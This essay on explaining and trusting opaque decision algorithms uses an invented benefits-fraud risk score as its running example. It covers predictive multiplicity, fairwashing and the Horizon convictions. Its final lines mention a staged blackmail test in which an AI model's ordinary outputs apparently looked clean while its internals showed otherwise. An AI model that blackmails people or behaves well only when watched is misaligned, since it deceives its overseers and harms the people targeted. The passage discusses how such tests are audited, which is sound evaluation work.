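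Whether a right answer reached on a wrong basis can justify a conclusion depends on the conclusion. Durán mentions Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which made accurate predictions although it misdescribed how the planets move. A navigator could reasonably believe its prediction of where Mars would appear that night without believing its account of the orbits. Similarly, N's record could justify the belief that a claim is more likely than average to be fraudulent, but not the belief that the claimant has done anything suspicious.

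This result would not trouble Durán and Jongsma, because they hold that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's action morally, and that the doctor must also consider what would be desirable for the patient. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They begin with this gap between epistemic and moral justification.

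If the agency telephones ten flagged claimants to ask for a document, it bothers about seven honest people, but if it stops their payments, it leaves about seven honest households without the money. The score is equally reliable either way, so its reliability can't be what makes the phone calls acceptable and stopping the payments unacceptable.

### Reasons for claimants and for the public

Even if the agency is permitted to use its score, it might owe the claimant an explanation. The best-known argument for a moral right to explanation is Vredenburgh's (2022). According to Huang and Grote, she bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", a person's interest in being able to stand up for herself with the relevant information. This interest covers both contesting a decision and seeking recourse.

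This argument explains part of what is wrong with N. A claimant whom D flags can learn which documents are missing and try to get them. If the agency truthfully told a claimant why N flagged her, she would learn only that it was because of her country code. She could complain of discrimination, but she could make her claim look better only by hiding where she comes from.

Critics of Vredenburgh doubt that self-advocacy can support the right to an explanation by itself. For example, a claimant who is too ill to challenge a decision would have little use for an explanation, but it seems odd to say that the agency therefore owes her none. Huang and Grote also cite Grote and Paulo (2025), who argue that most people affected could not make real use of explanations of algorithms, because interpreting them correctly requires statistical and specialist knowledge. An adviser could help people interpret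 these explanations.

Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for systems that largely determine what people can know, what they can have and what options they will face. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), Lazar holds that those who design and deploy such systems owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to work out whether the power over them is legitimate. The agency would owe this explanation even if every decision were correct and no claimant wanted to challenge one.

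An explanation for the public can be different from one for a claimant. The public needs to know who authorised the score, what it is for and which rules limit it, and the agency can explain this without knowing why the score flagged a particular claim. Huang and Grote add that public institutions should be able to defend their rules with principles that citizens share. A rule to check claims with missing documents probably meets that standard, but a rule to suspect people from a particular country does not, even if the statistics support it.

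Abiri is interested in whether people *believe* that power is rightful, which is how sociologists use the word "legitimacy". He calls opacity a legitimacy defect because people who can't learn why a system acted will see even accurate decisions as arbitrary. But he doesn't think that every output needs its own explanation. Where that isn't feasible, he suggests these substitutes:

- The operator publishes lasting principles that set out the model's purpose and its limits.
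- It sends a short letter in plain language when a decision has serious consequences.
- It offers a predictable way to get a second look, with a response that gives reasons.

The agency could do all of this. It might publish the principle that it uses the score to select claims for checking and never to end a payment, and promise a second look within 20 working days. Abiri cites research that found people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly.

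People may accept a decision because they are given a reason that played no part in it. Suppose the agency uses N and writes to the 800 claimants, "We are checking your claim because documents are missing." Documents are missing from all their files, so most people would probably accept this explanation. But it would be false, because N responded to the country code. The agency would gain legitimacy in the sociological sense by concealing what makes its conduct wrong. Published principles and letters are therefore good substitutes only if someone has tested that they match what the model does.

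### Do people meet the same standard?

According to Huang and Grote, Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object that a right to explanation would require far more transparency from algorithms than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice now provide. These critics conclude that defenders of the right should either revise it thoroughly or give it up, because holding algorithms to a different standard from traditional decision-making would have bad effects on how institutions work. Huang and Grote cite Zerilli and colleagues (2019) for a similar concern. Taylor adds that the available explanations may ignore context or miss what really made the difference.

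The agency's trial shows the harm such a double standard could do. In 100,000 claims, the caseworkers' own choices would catch about 900 frauds and flag 4,100 honest people, while the score would catch 1,500 frauds and flag 3,500 honest people. If the agency dropped the score because nobody could explain it, it would catch 600 fewer frauds a year and investigate 600 more honest people. If the caseworkers chose by instinct, their choices might be no easier to explain than the score.

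Huang and Grote respond that some explanations, such as counterfactuals, burden operators less than these critics suppose. This answers the complaint about burden, but not the worry that counterfactuals often miss the error a person needs to find.

A better reply, at least for public bodies, is that the standard isn't new. Abiri lists reasoned decisions and the possibility of review among the principles that make administrative power lawful. Stopping a payment on a caseworker's hunch would violate those principles, just as stopping it on a score without reasons would. The critics are more convincing about the choice of whom to investigate, since officials probably seldom explain why they opened one file rather than another.

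People may also misreport their own reasons, but a caseworker's stated reason can justify a decision even if it isn't what first made her suspicious. If she writes, "Your employer says you were still working in May," a reviewer can check whether this is true and whether it is enough to end the claim. When a model's score raises the suspicion, the agency can likewise require that a payment be stopped only because of a fact in the file that the claimant can dispute.

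This rule would treat people and models equally, but it wouldn't make the selection fair. An agency that used N could find a sound reason for every payment it stopped, because it would stop payments only to flagged claimants who had committed fraud. Honest people from one country would still be investigated far more often than honest people from elsewhere. A prejudiced caseworker could do the same harm on a smaller scale, since she handles perhaps 200 of the 5,000 flags and the model produces all of them. The agency should therefore test both. It can run the model on copies of old files with the country code changed, and give caseworkers matched files that differ only in the claimant's apparent origin. There is good reason to test the model first and more often, because it affects more claimants.

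## Why such justifications are fragile

Even if the agency stops a payment only because of a fact the claimant can dispute, it still uses the risk score to choose whom to investigate. The score's track record justifies that choice, and Huang and Grote note that a track record concerns the model as a whole, not individual decisions. The justification for all 5,000 flags in a year therefore depends on that one track record.

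A justification is fragile if one new fact can remove the support for many decisions at once and nobody can tell which of them would still be justified. Even a reliable score, one that is right about most people for years, can have a fragile justification, because fragility concerns what happens to past decisions once somebody finds a fault.

### A faulty rule and a faulty score

Two hypothetical faults at the agency have very different consequences. In the first, the law requires the agency to ignore arrears it recently paid when it counts a claimant's savings, but a programmer left this exception out of the code. After one claimant complains, the agency corrects the code and runs the old and new versions on all 100,000 claims. The outcomes differ for 400 of them. The agency can restore those payments and show the other 99,600 claimants that the error made no difference to them.

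The second fault is in the risk score. Investigators finish checking a random 500 of the year's 5,000 flagged claims and find 100 frauds, when they expected about 150 based on the score's past record. Chance alone would rarely change that number by more than 20, but the developer cannot find the cause. The score might work as well as ever for two-thirds of the claims and be nearly worthless for the rest, or it might be somewhat less accurate for all of them.

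The agency has no corrected score to compare with the old one, so it cannot list the claims that the fault affected. It flagged all 5,000 people on the grounds that about 30% of such claims are fraudulent, and that is no longer true. Breaking the results down by office would not help much. With 20 offices, each would have about 25 finished investigations, which is too few to reliably tell an office with seven or eight frauds from one with five.

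### Equally accurate models that flag different people

A developer can put many flags in doubt without finding any fault in the model. As in the example of the demolished housing estate, retraining the agency's forest with a new random seed can produce a different but equally accurate model. Suppose the new forest also flags 5,000 claims, but only 3,800 of them are ones the first forest flagged. The agency flagged the first forest's other 1,200 claims only because it happened to use that forest. If one of those claimants asks why she was flagged, the developer can point to facts in her file that raised her score, but an equally accurate model used the same facts and did not flag her.

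Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, study how common such conflicts are. They start with the most accurate model of a given type, h₀, and consider every model h of that type whose error rate is higher by no more than a small amount ε. They then calculate two figures for a dataset of n people:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

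The term in square brackets equals 1 when the two models give person i different predictions and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the operator switched to a single competing model.

The smallest example has 100 people in four groups of 25. Each of four models gets a different group wrong, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two models disagree on 50 people, and for every person, one model disagrees with the other three.

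They then measured multiplicity on eight American datasets about whether defendants or released prisoners would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. When they allowed one extra percentage point of error, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On the COMPAS data for arrests, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. On the data for violent crime, 72.9% of African-American defendants got conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

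These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the competing models that disagreed most. When they fitted 1,100 models by varying the settings of a standard method, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the COMPAS arrest data. Retraining with a new seed is closer to this second procedure. The models on these datasets were also not very accurate. The best one for the COMPAS arrest data misclassified about a third of the people, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement, because two models that predict yes or no can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. The agency's forests each make 4,000 mistakes (3,500 honest people flagged and 500 frauds missed), so they could disagree about at most 8,000 claims, and they disagree about 2,400.

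Opacity does not cause multiplicity. The models that Marx and colleagues compared were all linear, and a competent person could read them. An agency that replaced its random forest with a points table would still have to choose among several good tables, but people could see how the tables differed. In the best model for the COMPAS arrest data, being 25 or younger added almost nothing to the score, while in an equally accurate competitor it added about as much as having five or more prior offences. A court or legislature could debate how much youth should count, but it could not usefully debate a choice between forests that differ in their random seed.

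Models can also give different estimates of a person's risk even when all their yes-or-no predictions are the same. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with a person whose risk is 9.3% according to one model and 40.0% according to another. A caseworker who sees only the number would probably treat 9.3% and 40.0% as very different cases.

### Averaging, abstaining and drawing lots

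One remedy is to average many models. The agency could train 50 forests with different seeds and flag the 5,000 claims with the highest average scores. The effects of the seeds would mostly cancel out, so a second set of 50 would flag nearly the same people. But the developer would still have chosen the data, the features and the type of model, and other reasonable choices might flag other people. Marx and colleagues warn that a sample of models can understate multiplicity because it will not contain every competing model.

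Another remedy is to abstain when models disagree. Suppose the 3,800 claims that both forests flag include 1,300 frauds, and the 1,200 that only the first one flags include 200. If the agency dropped those 1,200 flags, it would avoid flagging 1,000 honest people but miss 200 frauds. That may be worthwhile, since only one in six of the disputed flags is correct. But if the agency trained 100 forests and required all of them to agree, it would drop many more flags, so which flags remain depends on how many models it trains.

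A third possibility is to choose the fairest of the competing models, which is a good approach if fairness is a real aim rather than just a tie-breaker. But this may not single out one model. On the COMPAS arrest data, Marx and colleagues found 102 competing models that were also within one percentage point of the best on their measure of fairness. They recommend no general remedy, but they want developers to report multiplicity as routinely as test error, so that the people affected can have a say.

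The public lottery most people would accept is arbitrary, but it gives everyone the same chance and draws again each year. The same forest may flag the same seasonal worker every year, and the agency tells her that the score reflects something about her claim. An operator who defends the forest by saying that a lottery is arbitrary too would be more convincing if the agency admitted that chance had decided the disputed cases and drew lots for them.

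### Explanations fitted afterwards

If several models fit the same decisions, an operator can use one model and explain its decisions with another. For example, an agency might use the earlier model N, which flags 800 people because of a country code. It could then publish model D, which flags the same people because of missing documents, as a readable summary of how its system works. Auditors often check such a summary by counting how often it agrees with the model, and D would agree with N every time.

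Researchers call this fairwashing. A plausible explanation can fit an unfair model very well, and the people who receive it have no way to tell that the model is unfair. Marx and colleagues suggest that evidence of competing models would help guard against this, because an auditor who knew that several models fitted the flags would see that a good fit proves little. If someone later changed the country codes in copies of the files and the flags disappeared, all 800 explanations would be discredited at once, and the other 4,200 flagged claimants would also have good reason to doubt theirs.

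Even a true explanation can mislead if the operator chooses which one to give. For example, the operator can choose a counterfactual that offers no grounds for a complaint. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) call abuses of roughly this sort "explanation hacking".

Explanations can also protect the officials who use a system. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, an author's summary of a case study of COMPAS, argues that a judge who follows a high score has a scientific-looking defence if the decision turns out badly, while one who departs from it has to justify herself and may take the blame alone. An explanation such as "prior arrests" makes the score even easier to follow. The study concludes that such explanations supply "defensibility more than understanding".

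The agency's caseworkers have a similar incentive. A caseworker who clears a flagged claimant may have to explain herself if he committed fraud, but nobody will criticise her for investigating an honest person with a high score. If the software explains the score as "long gap between jobs", she can copy that into her notes. Thousands of files would then seem to give a caseworker's own reason but only repeat an input to the score, and a fault in the score would undermine the notes as well.

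The study is conceptual and does not measure how often judges defer to scores. It recommends using interpretable models together with a real power to disagree. That power seems essential, because a caseworker who departs from a readable points table may be as exposed to blame as one who departs from a random forest's output.

### The Post Office Horizon convictions

The collapse of the Horizon prosecutions in Britain shows how fragile such justifications can be. Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu developed for the Post Office, which introduced it in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster, the person who ran the branch, for theft or fraud. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

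Until shortly before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had excluded computer-produced documents unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section. The lawyer Paul Marshall argues that the Commission's reasoning depended on two false beliefs: that operators can usually see computer errors and that operators usually cause them.

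Since the repeal, courts have applied a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the ...", in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence. They could not see the bugs, and the Post Office knew about some of them but did not tell the people it was prosecuting, according to Solicitors Journal.

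Sources disagree about how directly the presumption affected the Horizon cases. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* argues that the Post Office relied on it and that it was the central obstacle in subpostmaster Seema Misra's trial. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) reports that apparently nobody invoked it, but that it affected the cases anyway. Either way, defendants had to prove a fault in a system they could not examine.

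A system that usually works can still be a poor basis for a prosecution. Imagine 10,000 branches, of which 50 have dishonest managers who steal, while a bug creates a false shortfall in 100 others. The software is right about 99% of the branches, yet two-thirds of the shortfalls are false. Prosecutors see only the branches with shortfalls, so the system's general reliability tells them little about the people they are accusing. (These figures are invented.)

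The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2015, it also dismissed Second Sight, an independent investigation firm. This fits Cofone and Strandburg's warning that operators can use secrecy to serve their own interests at the public's expense, so nobody should accept their reasons for secrecy at face value.

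In December 2019, in a case brought by a group of subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls. This one finding cast doubt on hundreds of convictions. By 2021 courts had begun to overturn them, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the rest without individual appeals.

Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and 14,000 people have received more than £1.7 billion in compensation, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, a Press Association report from October 2026. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters and had still not finished reviewing those cases in July.

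The presumption apparently remains in force in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about it in January 2025 but does not seem to have published a response. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed that prosecutors should have to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. In March they proposed abolishing the presumption and requiring court rules that let people challenge computer evidence, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records.

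Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House he had the impression that the minister would instead change the Criminal Procedure Rules. He asked her to change the rules for civil cases too, which matters because one subpostmaster, Lee Castleton, went bankrupt after challenging the Post Office in a civil case. He also described her account of stricter rules abroad, such as Germany's requirement that computer systems meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. According to Hansard, he said that criminal justice in those countries had not "ground to a halt".

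### What carries over from Horizon

Programmers wrote Horizon's code by hand. The system was opaque because it was secret, large and complex, but a person could in principle have understood it. The case is therefore no evidence that learned models fail more often than written software, and multiplicity played no part because Horizon was not trained on data. The case also shows that code an expert could understand gives little protection if no independent expert gets to inspect it.

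The burden of proof does carry over to learned models, because if a court presumes that a model works, the accused has to find a fault that even the developer may be unable to explain. Disclosure would have helped the subpostmasters a great deal, because experts could have looked for bugs and for records of earlier failures, but it would help less with a learned score. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because courts now receive uncertain outputs from probabilistic models, such as those that identify suspects from biometric data.

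The agency's claimants may be better off in one respect than the people accused on the basis of Horizon's figures. Those figures were themselves the evidence that a crime had happened, whereas a risk score is only a reason to examine a claim. If the agency uses the score for nothing else, a faulty score need not lead to a false verdict.

### Containing the damage

The best reply to the fragility argument is that an operator can prepare for a justification to fail by requiring evidence from outside the model, limiting what the model is used for, and keeping a log of each version.

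Suppose the agency discovers the unexplained fault in its score only at the end of the year, after it has investigated all 5,000 flagged claims and stopped 1,000 payments for fraud. In 920 of those 1,000 cases, caseworkers read the decisive document themselves. Those decisions remain justified, because the document would support them even if the claim had been picked at random. In the other 80, caseworkers relied on a date that the language model had extracted from a letter, and nobody checked it against the letter. Reading those 80 letters at three minutes each would take four hours. The agency can therefore establish which decisions to stop payments remain justified, but it cannot undo the investigations of the 4,000 honest people.

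Restricting the score's use limits how many decisions the fault affects. If the housing and childcare offices had also used the score, the agency would have to review their decisions too. Logs can limit how many past flags are in doubt. An update weakens the evidence from the old track record, but if the agency could trace the fault to an update on 1 March, the evidence for about 830 flags from January and February would still hold. To trace it, the agency would need the old versions, the data they used and a record of which version scored each claim.

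Evidence can look independent when it is not. The Post Office used an earlier accounting program, Capture, in some branches during the 1990s. The CCRC, the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice in England and Wales, has referred three convictions linked to Capture to the Court of Appeal. One is the conviction of Narinder Aujla, who spent four months in prison after he could not account for £10,000. He had covered smaller losses with his own money because of discrepancies on his balance sheets, yet a prosecutor could treat those payments as separate evidence that money was missing. At the agency, "gap between jobs" in a caseworker's notes would likewise not be independent evidence if the gap came from a date that the language model had misread.

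The operator is also a poor judge of which decisions still hold when its software is faulty. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that the Post Office has opposed Capture appeals by citing evidence unrelated to the software, while an advisory group says there is a "clear case" that the convictions are unsafe. Relying on logs also means relying on the operator. The Post Office knew about bugs in Horizon, but that knowledge did not help the defendants because the Post Office did not disclose it.

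## How opacity shifts governance toward trust

An operator's logs protect the people it makes decisions about only if the operator keeps the logs honestly and hands them over when something goes wrong. The invented agency's claimants cannot check whether it does this, so they have to trust the agency or someone who has checked. They therefore need to know when that trust is reasonable.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

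Since Annette Baier's work in 1986, philosophers have distinguished trust from reliance by the fact that trust can be betrayed. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, and it can only be disappointed. Someone whose dishwasher breaks down may be disappointed, for example, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. If a neighbour promises to feed her cat and doesn't, she can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology.

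Katherine Hawley explained the difference in terms of commitment. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) sets out her account and extends it to hospitals. To trust someone to do something is to rely on her to do it and to believe that she has a commitment to do it. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but not rely on her to meet it. Neither attitude fits where there is no commitment. In Hawley's example, a woman often brings too much lunch to work and gives the leftovers to a colleague. He may come to rely on the food, but he has no reason to distrust her if she eats it all one day.

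A claimant relies on the agency's software to send her payment on Friday, and she trusts the agency to keep its published promise never to end a payment because of a risk score. If the software crashes, she is disappointed, but software can't betray her because it never promised her anything. The agency betrays her if it learns in March that the score has gone wrong and says nothing until December.

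A person or body is trustworthy if it will keep its commitments, whether or not people trust it. Claimants may trust an agency that hides its errors and distrust one that corrects them.

Hawley thought that we don't need to distinguish between trustworthiness and reliability in groups and institutions. De Proost and Pozzi disagree, partly because some people can't choose whom they rely on. A Black patient in the United States may have good reason to distrust the healthcare system and still have to go to hospital when she is ill. Hawley's definition excludes this case, because it makes distrust a kind of *not* relying. Benefit claimants are in a similar position, since no other office will pay their rent. The agency therefore can't treat the 100,000 claims it receives each year as a sign that people trust it.

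An institution can also be opaque even if its software isn't. De Proost and Pozzi discuss NarxCare, a system that estimates how likely American patients are to misuse opioids. Patients with a high score have no effective way to clear their records or learn what raised the score, and staff often believe the score over the patient. Publishing the formula would help with only part of this, because a patient would still need to know who can correct an entry and whether anyone will listen to her.

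### From opacity to other people's word

The argument that opacity makes governance depend on trust has three premises:

1. Governing a system requires grounds for accepting its decisions.
2. People get those grounds by checking for themselves or from others who have checked.
3. Opacity prevents most people from checking for themselves, and sometimes prevents everyone.

If all three are true, most people's acceptance has to rest on what others tell them.

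The first premise is false if accepting a decision only means putting up with it, since a claimant who needs the money will put up with a lot. The premise is much more plausible if accepting a decision means treating it as justified, as a judge does when she upholds it.

The second premise seems to hold as long as checking includes more than reading the model. A caseworker who compares an extracted date with the original letter has checked it. A claimant who knows she committed no fraud has, in a sense, checked her own flag and found it wrong. But she can't tell from her own case whether the score wrongly flags 35 honest people a year or 3,500.

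The third premise is too strong. Opacity prevents people from inspecting the mechanism, but they can still check an output if there is another way to find the answer. The document reader's dates therefore require little trust. The risk score requires much more, because checking one flag takes an investigation and checking the score takes thousands.

Opacity also changes what the public must trust other people about. The public can take an engineer's word for how a machine works if she understands it. But when nobody understands it, anyone vouching for the machine can at most say that they tested it properly and reported all the results, so the public depends less on experts' understanding and more on testers' honesty and thoroughness.

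### Can public figures replace trust?

One objection is that outcome data make trust unnecessary. If the agency publishes how many people it flags and how many of them committed fraud, anyone can calculate the error rate.

The operator often decides what to publish, which weakens this objection. Suppose the agency announces that its score is 96% accurate. This is true, because the score is right about the 1,500 fraudsters it flags and the 94,500 honest people it doesn't. But 70% of its flags are wrong, and a score that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

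The operator may also control the labels. If 500 of the honest people the agency flags never answer the investigators' letters, and the agency records their silence as fraud, the share of flags that count as correct rises from 30% to 40%, although the score hasn't changed. An outsider would need the case files to notice the false labels.

Sometimes the relevant data don't exist. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how people fared when AI helped to triage, advise on or decide their cases. The evaluations it did find covered the experience of the system's operators and relied on self-reported time savings and satisfaction, not independent assessment.

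The objection is stronger when someone other than the operator or the vendor holds the records. Hospitals knew which patients had developed sepsis, so researchers could test Epic's model without depending on Epic's figures. Courts keep records of evictions, and a researcher could compare them with a list of flagged claimants if the law gave her access to the list. Readers would still have to trust the researcher, but she would have a reason to be careful because another researcher could repeat her work. Public data can reduce the need for trust a good deal, though they rarely remove it.

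### Experts, bureaucracies and opaque models

Another objection is that none of this is new, because people have always depended on experts they couldn't check. The philosopher John Hardwig started the modern discussion of this dependence in 1985. Teams do much research in which no single member could vouch for the whole result, and he later called the members' trustworthiness "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

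Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, gives everyday examples of trust in experts. People leave their homes because forecasters tell them a hurricane is coming, and a patient could fully follow her doctor's reasoning only if she had similar training. Ross thinks people want transparency in AI mainly as a proxy for trustworthiness. If a system can be shown to be trustworthy in another way, using it may be ethical even though it is opaque.

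Governments have also long depended on processes they can't follow. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, takes from Rousseau the point that rulers need bureaucracies because they can't be everywhere. But bureaucracies are hard to see into, so rulers also need specialists and auditors to watch them. Schliesser thinks managing this sort of ignorance has been part of the art of government since the eighteenth century, and that language models intensify the problem without creating a new kind. Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on the essay, agrees that relying on language models is much like relying on human experts. He adds that earlier computers made many processes more transparent, so language models may be undoing that progress.

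*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) gives the best reply. A person who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers and builders, not the bridge. Likewise, a scientist who uses an instrument she doesn't understand trusts a colleague who does and can answer for it. If the instrument is an essentially opaque model, no such colleague exists, and Koskinen describes reliance on it as blind. The scientist can ask the technician, and the technician can ask the developer, but none of them knows enough to take full responsibility for how the model gets its results.

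In one of her examples, researchers designed a small, colourful patch that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else it shows. It isn't entirely clear why the patch works. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster but might miss a less obvious mistake, and no developer could provide a full list of the mistakes to expect.

Koskinen also considers whether a scientist could take responsibility for the model as if it were part of her own mind. People answer for what they claim to remember, even though nobody fully understands their own memory. Koskinen responds that science doesn't accept a claim just because of what went on in somebody's head. The scientist has to offer a public justification that others can examine, and with an opaque model she may not have one.

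Koskinen accepts that opacity is harmless when a model only suggests a hypothesis and people justify it by other means. Something similar happens when the agency uses the score to pick out a claim and a caseworker stops the payment because of a document. The caseworker can answer for that decision, but nobody can answer in the same way for the choice of whom to investigate, so her argument applies to that choice.

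Koskinen's standard may be too strict, since people used litmus for centuries before anyone could explain its chemistry. Her argument about value judgments is harder to dismiss. Scientists have to trust their colleagues to make acceptable trade-offs between risks. A manager at the agency chose to flag 5,000 claims rather than 3,000, and she can defend that choice. But the score may also spare office workers at the expense of seasonal workers, a trade-off nobody chose. The agency can take responsibility for that trade-off after measuring it, but it can't vouch for trade-offs it hasn't thought to look for.

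The comparison with bureaucracies also weakens after something goes wrong. D. S. Battistoli, another commenter on Schliesser's essay, argues that a ruler could send an auditor to find out why officials had produced a bad result, but no auditor can do this for a language model. That is somewhat overstated, because researchers can trace parts of some outputs. Schliesser shares the worry but doesn't rule out better methods. Investigators learn from a plane crash by working backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder. Language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder, so people may learn less from each failure.

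Schliesser cites George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, for the point that air safety investigators may guard against a possible cause simply because they can't rule it out. This habit is worth copying. If the agency's score got worse after a software update, the agency could undo the update without first proving that the update was to blame.

In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, Tshilidzi Marwala accepts that AI replaces one form of opacity with another, but he thinks the new form is deeper. People can question and appeal a flawed human judgment, but a biased algorithm may make millions of decisions a day, too many for ordinary appeals to handle. Scale is a separate problem from opacity, since a badly coded savings rule can also harm thousands of people. Unlike with an opaque model, though, a programmer can find the mistake in the rule and list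 everyone it affected.

### How a chain of assurances weakens

Most claimants will never test the score themselves, so they depend on a chain of assurances. Suppose the investigators say that they labelled past cases correctly, the developer says that the score performed well on those cases, an auditor says that the developer's tests were adequate, and a regulator says that the auditor is competent. If each assurance is sound 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four are sound is

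0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

With ten assurances it would be about 60%.

The assurances may not be independent, but the chance that all four are sound would still be between 80% and 95%. It would be 95% if the unsound ones always occurred together, and 80% if no two ever did. Each figure is the chance that a claimant who accepts the score has the grounds she thinks she has. This differs from the chance that the score is accurate, because a careless auditor may approve a score that happens to be good.

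Independence matters much more when one auditor serves as a backup for another. Suppose each of two auditors would catch a serious fault 80% of the time. If they work separately, both will miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second auditor reuses the first one's data and methods, and so misses whatever the first misses, both will miss it 20% of the time, which is no better than having one auditor. The second report would still make people more confident.

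The last step of Herrera and Calderón's procedure deliberately lengthens the chain of trust by having the operator delegate trust to institutions that oversee the system. This makes sense for claimants, who mostly lack the time and skill to check anything, but it works only if the institutions deserve the trust. If the agency appointed its own oversight board, decided which files the board could see and could dismiss its members, claimants who trusted the board would in effect be trusting the agency.

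### Explanations that raise trust

People can come to trust a system more without the system becoming any better. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a decision and had ruled against them. Some participants read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives the average answers on seven-point scales:

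| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel that the court respects them. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

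As UCD Smurfit School describes the experiment, the groups differed in the explanation they received, not in whether the ruling or the explanation was sound. This design can show that explanations raise trust, but it can't separate deserved trust from undeserved trust. To do that, researchers would also have to vary the quality of the ruling. Here are some invented results for the intention to appeal:

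| | Sound ruling | Unsound ruling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Reassuring explanation | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Informative explanation | 4.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

The informative explanation is better because it discourages appeals against sound rulings and encourages appeals against unsound ones. But in a study that compared only averages, the reassuring explanation would appear more successful.

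The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, used a more suitable design for credit decisions, testing whether participants could identify errors caused by incorrect data or by flaws in the algorithm's logic. It compared four kinds of explanation, ranging from an overview of the available data to one that included the exact rule for judging creditworthiness. This kind of test measures whether an explanation helps people notice when they shouldn't trust a decision.

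An AI-assisted ruling may not always deserve trust. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes a study by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis in which AI models argued both sides of real appeal cases before an AI judge. Across 20 configurations, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and more than 90% in the most extreme pairings. Suttle says a judge should be open to persuasion, but shouldn't be swayed by an especially skilled advocate. A litigant with a weak advocate might trust such a judge less after an honest explanation of how it behaves.

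The effect on appeals matters because appeals correct errors. In an earlier example, 350 of the agency's wrongly flagged claimants appealed and 210 won. Suppose a friendlier letter persuades 100 of the 350 not to appeal. If all 100 would have lost, the letter has spared them and the agency the trouble of unsuccessful appeals. If they are typical, 60 of them would have won and will remain wrongly flagged. A survey of claimants' trust in the agency might give the same result in both cases.

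Distrust is sometimes reasonable and protects people from further harm. But De Proost and Pozzi observe that people trying to increase trust in medical AI generally assume that the public is failing to trust bodies that deserve it. An agency that finds that group B trusts it less than group A should therefore check its error rates before rewriting its letters.

### What makes trust well placed

Trust is well placed if the trusted body is likely to keep its commitments even when that is inconvenient. Someone who can't examine a model can still learn a good deal about this by asking whether the people who check the model are independent, what they have access to, what happens to an operator that breaks its word, and whether bad news comes out even when the operator would rather it didn't.

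Auditors aren't independent if the operator can dismiss them for unwelcome findings, as the Post Office dismissed Second Sight. One remedy is for operators to pay into a common fund, which a regulator uses to pay auditors it appoints.

Auditors also need more than a model's outputs. An auditor who could only submit files for scoring and read the results might discover that the agency's score responded to a country code, if she thought to vary the code. But she couldn't learn which tests the agency had run and left out of its report, or what the developer had trained the score to predict. The choice of what to predict explained the racial disparity in the American health-care score.

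Some tests of language models require access to their internals. In the staged blackmail scenario, for example, an auditor who saw only Claude Sonnet 4.5's ordinary outputs would have recorded a perfect result.

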